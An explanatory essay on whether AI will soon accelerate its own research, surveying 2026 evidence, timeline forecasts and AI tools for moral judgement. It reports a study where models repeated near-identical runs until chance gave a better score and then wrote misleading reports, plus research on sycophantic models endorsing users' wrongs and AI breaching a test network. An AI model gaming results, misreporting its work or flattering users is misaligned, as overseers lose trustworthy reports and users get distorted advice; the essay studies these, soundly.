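Returns diminish severely, since ten million times as much effort brings only about three centuries of progress. But the effort in the third row is enough for a century of progress, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario is the fourth row. In that scenario, training runs have already reached their maximum size when AI matches human researchers, and other improvements are about 30% slower than today. They therefore expect great acceleration even if AI never speeds up its own development.

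A software feedback loop could make the increase larger still. In such a loop, better AI software does more research, which produces even better software without new chips. But the loop could also slow down and stop. The first AI researchers might build a generation that performs twice as well, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, with the gains continuing to shrink.

Suppose each doubling of the total research done on AI software makes the software 2^r times as efficient, and software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take just over two years at r = 1.5 but nearly 27 years at r = 0.7. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that software performance has usually more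 than doubled when research effort doubled, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at about even. The past evidence may overstate the effect of research effort, because researchers' computing power for experiments was also growing.

### Experiments and factories

So far the calculation treats research as pure thought, but much of it is physical work and waiting for results. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, then spent most of the next eleven months testing and manufacturing it. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved at most two days. If thinking takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project goes only twice as fast. For the project to go ten times as fast, the steps that AI can't speed up must take no more than a tenth of the original time.

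MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields don't have to hold back fast ones. Enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth overall, even if medicine and particle physics stood still. In fields that depend on experiments, AI could reuse old data, simulate some tests and plan the rest with the equivalent of millions of years of human work. Companies would also have strong reasons to run more experiments in parallel. To allow for the remaining delays, they raise the required growth in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the ten million-fold growth in their conservative scenario.

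This allowance works only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it can't, even a ten-million-fold increase in thinking won't make a six-month drug trial finish any sooner. The point about averages is true, but it changes what "a century in a decade" would mean. The last century produced penicillin and the jet engine as well as theorems, and a decade with a hundred years of progress in mathematics but only two in medicine would feel very different from that.

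Manufacturing is another limit. The reply is that robots could eventually build more robots, factories and power stations, so human labour would no longer limit production. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might then double every few years, or even every few months. They accept that people would have to help build the first robots, so growth would start fairly gradually. Their estimates of later growth are much more speculative than those for software.

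Fourteen Google DeepMind researchers expect superintelligence to come through a cascade of breakthroughs rather than one sudden leap, but they concede that "runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out". *DeepMind argues against the singularity* summarises their paper.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Early evidence from AI companies on whether AI is speeding up research is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing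 power and investment.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The company had released four models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process ran by itself. His account is compatible with the October finding if AI speeds up parts of the work, such as finding bugs, while people still limit the speed of the whole process. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a systematic assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview and has products to promote.

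METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a larger effect at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

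Anthropic's safeguards may have lagged behind the acceleration. The company has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research, and in November METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

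Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling it through better methods alone means finding them perhaps two to three times faster. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times experiments, so labour must become four to nine times as productive if experiments don't increase. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

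Her model assumes that more labour can partly replace experiments. Making discoveries ten times faster would then take a hundred times the labour, which a large population of AIs might supply. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a stricter case, in which work other than coding is a true bottleneck and faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If researchers spend half their time on that other work, output can at most double. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

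AI might also ease the bottleneck by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. In Cotra's simple model, making experiments 2.3 times as productive would speed up discovery by about 50%.

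Inventing something new proved harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique, and neither had internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently copied older methods and achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still fell short of the published technique.

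*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

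These results suggest that AI is speeding up well-specified work much more than the choice of what to work on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore extended METR's tests to include tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI most easily where a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and proofs but rarely for moral questions. If that continues, AI will speed up technology well before it speeds up moral reasoning.

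### Two sudden jumps

AI can do research quickly in a field like mathematics, which needs no laboratory. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous problems that have each carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Together, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of working around the clock. People may have contributed more than these figures suggest. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which the company denies having seen.

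MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect progress to accelerate most on problems like this, because a computer could check the proof and nobody had to build anything. But the proof had little immediate effect on anyone's life. Engineers had been designing aircraft with the same equations for decades and could carry on as before.

Computer security also needs no factories, but a sudden jump in ability there is dangerous. In April 2026, an AI model broke into a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run, as the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The newer model's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never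 succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the jump took about eight months, slightly less than governments needed to negotiate the Montreal Protocol.

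## Are forecasts of early superintelligence overstated?

If AI takes over AI research in 2060, people will have a generation to prepare, however fast AI improves afterward, but if it happens next year, they will have almost no time. Well-informed people defend both dates. Most of them forecast a milestone just short of superintelligence, such as AI that matches the best human experts, and they rarely choose the same one.

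### The leading forecasts

Ord's essay for Forethought gathers several prominent forecasts, including his own. One comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Another comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who has long expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events).

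| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "Almost certainly" by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 (most likely year 2028) | 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of progress | 2038 | 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
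| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Median only |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | Median only |

A single year leaves out most of what these forecasters believe. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then and spread the rest over a long tail of later dates. The panel's dates assume that its milestone, which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2039 falls from 25% to roughly 20% (0.8 × 0.25), and the experts' median moves from 2050 to the late 2050s.

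Ord still gave 2038 as his median in his summer interview with Wiblin, though he couldn't rule out nine months. Kokotajlo's group has changed its dates much more. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is when a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August he gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's whole research staff, before 2029. By November all the group's forecasters expected one in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

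Their main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused four fifths of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even the most aggressive model used by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. Either that model or METR's estimate must be badly wrong, and they admit they could not find what was wrong with the model. They also extended several other trends, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some of those also rely on Anthropic's own data. METR's estimate was also much lower when it included other developers' models. This seems like weak evidence for moving a forecast by more than a year in three months.

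### How much of the disagreement is about milestones?

Much of the forecasting of early superintelligence is overstated. A panel of experts and superforecasters expected AGI to arrive about twenty years after AI could complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert dated the software milestone to 2030 and AGI to 2050, and the median superforecaster dated them to 2028 and 2047.

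The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms human professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, in every sector, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Its question also asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. An AI that could run a weapons laboratory but managed schools poorly would fail this test. It might well pass Ord's, which is about power and the pace of research. So someone could accept both 2038 for Ord's milestone and 2050 for the panel's.

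The forecasts also differ in their political assumptions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that since August the AI Futures Project has given dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The panel's question had no such condition. If governments stopped AI development next year, the panel would have to count that as a delay, while the AI Futures forecasts would not apply.

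But some of the disagreement is real. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was about 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Their ranges still overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging the three curves would be a reasonable approach. By early 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate later and Erdil had moved his earlier, although Kokotajlo has since moved his earlier again.

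### The case for slower change

Predictions of human-level AI have a long record of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them in five or perhaps ten years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

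The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the best explanation of why such predictions go wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them. Each step takes time, and better AI mainly speeds up the first. American factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

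AI shows some of the same delay. According to slides by Narayanan, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The two men's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, noted in September 2025 that almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%. These figures are now old, but the obstacles behind them are hard to remove. Air traffic controllers still use mid-20th-century technology, even though the harm from the delays is obvious.

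The argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was a bad reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough would be a bad reason to abandon it. But a theory compatible with any advance in capability is hard to test by watching AI improve.

The cost of running AI agents on long tasks is a separate reason to expect delay. An agent that rereads its whole record at every step does about a hundred times as much reading on a task with ten times as many steps, unless its developers find a way to shorten the record. Failures raise the cost further. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in any hour of work and finishes half of all eight-hour tasks, it will finish a quarter of 16-hour tasks and 6% of 32-hour tasks. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. Retrying is cheap if a computer can check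 the result, but if a person has to check it, every failure uses up human time.

However, prices are falling quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that is a hundred times too expensive becomes affordable in less than two years. High costs may delay the automation of long tasks, but probably not by decades.

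The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is more serious. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It predicted 90% reliability only for tasks that take hours or days. Most jobs consist largely of work that is hard to check. In one METR study, AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought the true effect was larger, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. But in an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast.

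The same gap affected the scoring of *AI 2027*. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts replied that this number mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. The criticism was fair at the time, but if METR is right about Anthropic, the speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario.

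Company leaders also have financial reasons to exaggerate, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't show that they are false. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep everyone safe, a belief that suits those people. Researchers who take the danger seriously have also doubted the companies' dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the company's prediction is unlikely to come true. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of expert forecasts fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings.

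### Whose predictions have held?

The best check so far is by Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd.

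| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025: 60% chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: three-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
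| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment by now | No large effect |

The mathematics result is the most embarrassing for the forecasters. The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late, and Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something similar in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

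These misses are not independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one, which made several of his forecasts too slow. One lasting acceleration could explain most of the results in the table. The results also cover only eighteen months, and none of them tests whether AI will go on to reach superintelligence.

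Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anything they expected in six months was likely to take six to 18 months. The same correction would move Amodei's January 2026 forecast of powerful AI in "one or two years" to between 2027 and 2032, though a rule drawn from short forecasts may not hold for longer ones. His original window of 2026 or 2027 still has a year left.

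Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts about the economy have held up well. Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need software engineers and release new software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other office jobs once AI can do every well-defined task, because people will still have to do the work between the tasks.

They also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. This bolder prediction is close to failing. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals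 led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Strictly speaking, the prediction stands because AI has only drawn level, but few people would now expect it to hold.

They have also changed their emphasis. In September 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, though they admitted in a footnote that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and think institutions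 need serious reform to cope. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace for society.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a story about the years up to 2026 that Narayanan and Kapoor call eerily accurate about the technology. It was mostly wrong about the effects on society, as he has conceded. *AI 2027* has the same pattern so far. Its revenue forecast was too low, but the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario imagined for mid-2026, and its largest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. On this evidence, the people who expected rapid progress have been better than Narayanan and Kapoor at predicting what AI can do, but worse at predicting how soon it changes most people's lives.

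Sceptics have brought their own dates much closer. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, on how short "long" timelines have become. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant AGI in ten to twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty. Ten to twenty years now counts as long. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5.

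A change of opinion is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because forecasters read one another and can all shift in the same direction by mistake. Toner's observation also doesn't apply to every forecaster. The panel's median forecast for AGI is still more than twenty years away, and the panel gives a one in five chance that AGI will not arrive this century.

### What "overstated" can mean

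Someone who calls the warnings overstated may mean that very capable AI will come late, that its effects will spread slowly, or that there is therefore time to prepare. Evidence for either of the first two claims does not establish the third. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) similarly divides the opposing view into the claims that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. A person can believe that AI will automate AI research in 2028 and still doubt that the economy will look very different in 2035.

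Even if AI arrives late and spreads slowly, governments could need to start preparing now. Suppose Erdil is right that AI won't be able to do all remote work until 2045, and that businesses take another thirty years to adopt it. Governments that begin work on a treaty now have 19 years until 2045, one year more than it took after Hiroshima to ban most nuclear tests. If they decide that 2045 is too far away to worry about and begin in 2035, a treaty that takes as long as the test ban will arrive in 2053, eight years after AI can do all remote work.

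The danger may also come long before the milestone. In the same slow scenario, a much weaker AI might help a small group make a pathogen in 2032, when most firms and schools have barely changed how they work. If only one person in a thousand had access to that AI, about eight million people would have it, and in the misuse calculation, it is enough for one of them to act. Nuclear technology also did great harm before it was widely adopted. The first full-scale power station to supply a public grid opened in 1956, eleven years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nuclear plants still produce only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

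Slow adoption can even increase the danger, because it slows defenders too. A criminal can use a new hacking tool the day he gets it, while a hospital may need years to replace its old software. AI research is another exception to slow adoption, since a company can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for hospitals or insurers to change anything. Narayanan replies that making researchers more productive doesn't always speed up science, and that ideas become more alike if everyone consults the same models. He may be right, but his argument is about how research works, and the history of electric motors does little to support it.

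Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of safety on a claim separate from slow adoption, that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right aims. They say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Anyone who concludes from their work that there is plenty of time needs this claim too, and it is much more disputed than the claim about adoption. They oppose drastic measures, which they think would do more harm than good if AI is a normal technology, and a reviewer in the law journal Jotwell takes them to mean that new laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature. But they want governments to make society more resilient now, and Narayanan thinks a fully automatic cycle of self-improvement would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. Ord, whose dates are much earlier than theirs, also thinks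 it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026)).

### The cost of false alarms

Warnings that seem to fail make later ones less believable. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm about AI every year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on "giant AI experiments". One of the triggers for the September 2026 wave was Jacob Coxon's public resignation from his research job at Anthropic, with a warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks that the panic and the hype distract lawmakers from the systems people already use. If the decade ends without a catastrophe, many people will forget that Coxon described it only as a possibility.

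Research on tornadoes suggests that this harm is real. Most American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

Yet anyone who waits for certainty before warning of a disaster will warn too late. If preparation costs a tenth as much as the disaster and reliably prevents it, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the chance is just over 10%, about nine in ten warnings will be false alarms, but it will still have been right to act on all of them. Successful preparation can also make a sound warning look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle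 dates after 1999, little went wrong when 2000 arrived, and many people decided that the problem had been invented.

Forecasters can at least avoid making a sound forecast look like a failed one. By Kokotajlo's figures in early 2026, his single most likely year had a 73% chance of passing without the milestone. Ord observes that academics may offer a year as a median, but most people hear it as the date from which they may complain that the event hasn't happened. He expected this to happen to *AI 2027*, which was meant as an illustration but which news outlets reported as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's own median was already later than 2027 when the piece was written. Lifland and colleagues have now named 2027 again, this time as a forecast. Their forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down, but few critics will remember that if the year passes without a superhuman AI researcher.

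## Could AI help people become wiser in time?

If AI takes over AI research within a few years, education, public debate and law reform will probably be too slow to prepare people for what follows, and moral bioenhancement would be slower still. Some writers hope that AI can make people wiser, and have proposed three ways. AI tools could help people reason, forecast and negotiate while people still make the decisions. People could instead hand the hardest moral questions to a superintelligence. Or they could first make the world safe, then deliberate for centuries or longer before doing anything they can't undo.

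AI could make people wiser and still leave them less prepared. Suppose technology advances ten times as fast as before and moral thinking three times as fast. After ten years, people would have made a century's worth of technological progress at the old pace, but only thirty years' worth of progress in thinking about how to use it. To avoid this gap, AI has to speed up moral development at least as much as it speeds up technology.

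### Tools for better judgement

MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to start building tools that check arguments as people make them, forecast the results of policies and help rivals strike deals. Negotiators often miss a deal that would suit both sides because neither dares to reveal how much it would concede. Suppose one country offers inspections of three laboratories but would accept ten, while another demands twenty but would settle for eight. Each could brief an AI delegate in confidence. The delegates would compare instructions, find that any number from eight to ten would suit both, report "nine" and erase everything else. Both governments would have to be sure that the delegates had erased the rest and that neither delegate was secretly working for the other side.

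The best-known experiment on AI and public deliberation is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether the state should provide free childcare. An AI model drafted many group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to statements written by human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. A further trial, with about 200 people chosen to represent the British population, gave similar results.

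The AI did only modestly better than the human mediators, who were not professionals. The experiment also measured agreement rather than moral judgement, and people can agree on something immoral, as a group of Liverpool slave merchants in 1790 probably could have about the slave trade. Mediation is still useful where people already want roughly the right thing but can't agree on the terms, as in the negotiations over sharing pathogens and vaccines.

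AI can also correct false beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted about two months. This result concerns the accuracy of people's beliefs, and the same skill at persuasion can also mislead them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

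AI has almost caught up with the best human forecasters. According to Wilson, the professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question in the summer's Metaculus comparison had a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute had already concluded in July that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a separate test.

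That result was for a team of the ten best AI systems. A team of all 274 trailed by 12.08 points per question, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. So a government that wants good AI forecasts has to know which systems to trust. Metaculus can rank them because its questions have answers within months, but nobody can build a similar record on whether a new technology will destroy civilisation.

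These scores measure only accuracy. A good forecaster can tell a government how likely a virus is to escape from a laboratory, but not how much risk the government is justified in imposing on other countries. The forecast would be just as useful to someone who wanted the virus to escape. Better forecasts help with the lack of foresight that Tegmark and Ord describe, but they don't improve people's motives.

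### Advice about right and wrong

Many people already ask AI for moral advice, and it often flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

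The researchers then tested how such advice affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight turns, half with a flattering model and half with a franker one. On seven-point scales, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. In one of these, telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint suggests a possible reason for the harm: the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their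 point of view.

Unlike the forecasting scores, these results concern moral judgement. In the imagined quarrels, flattery moved people away from the forum's verdict, which serves as a rough standard. In the real ones, nobody else judged who was at fault, so some people who refused to apologise may have been right. The experiments also lacked a group that received no advice, so part of the difference may come from the franker model making people more willing to apologise, which would be good news about what honest AI could do.

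People may not notice when AI influences their moral judgement. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant first read an argument by ChatGPT either for or against the sacrifice. Their judgements shifted towards the argument they had read, but most said they would have judged the same way without it. The study can't show whether the arguments improved their judgement, because philosophers disagree about the right answer.

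MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to favour honest AI because they assume users will prefer truthful and reliable models. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. If companies give customers what they like, competition may make AI a worse moral adviser even while its forecasts improve.

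### Coherent extrapolated volition

A more ambitious proposal is to let a superintelligence work out what people would want if they were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the deeper sense, box B, his "volition".

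The superintelligence would extend this idea to all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. Yudkowsky describes three things that should make it cautious:

- "Spread" is the unpredictability of what a person would want.
- "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana.
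- "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once someone explained it. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. It would need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to stop them making a mistake. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

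This approach is attractive because nobody would have to program today's moral views into the machine. A similar machine in 1700 might have opposed slavery, even though most people in power accepted slavery at the time, if those people would have changed their minds after learning and thinking more.

But nobody knows how to build such a machine. Yudkowsky wrote that attempting it with ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that human values may not converge, and that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

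The designers would also have to make moral choices that the machine was supposed to make for them. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the AI would disregard his wish to kill. But another man might be ashamed of his pity and wish he were more ruthless, and making him more like the person he wishes to be would make him worse. The proposal depends on the hopeful prediction that he would drop that wish if he knew more and grew up among kinder people.

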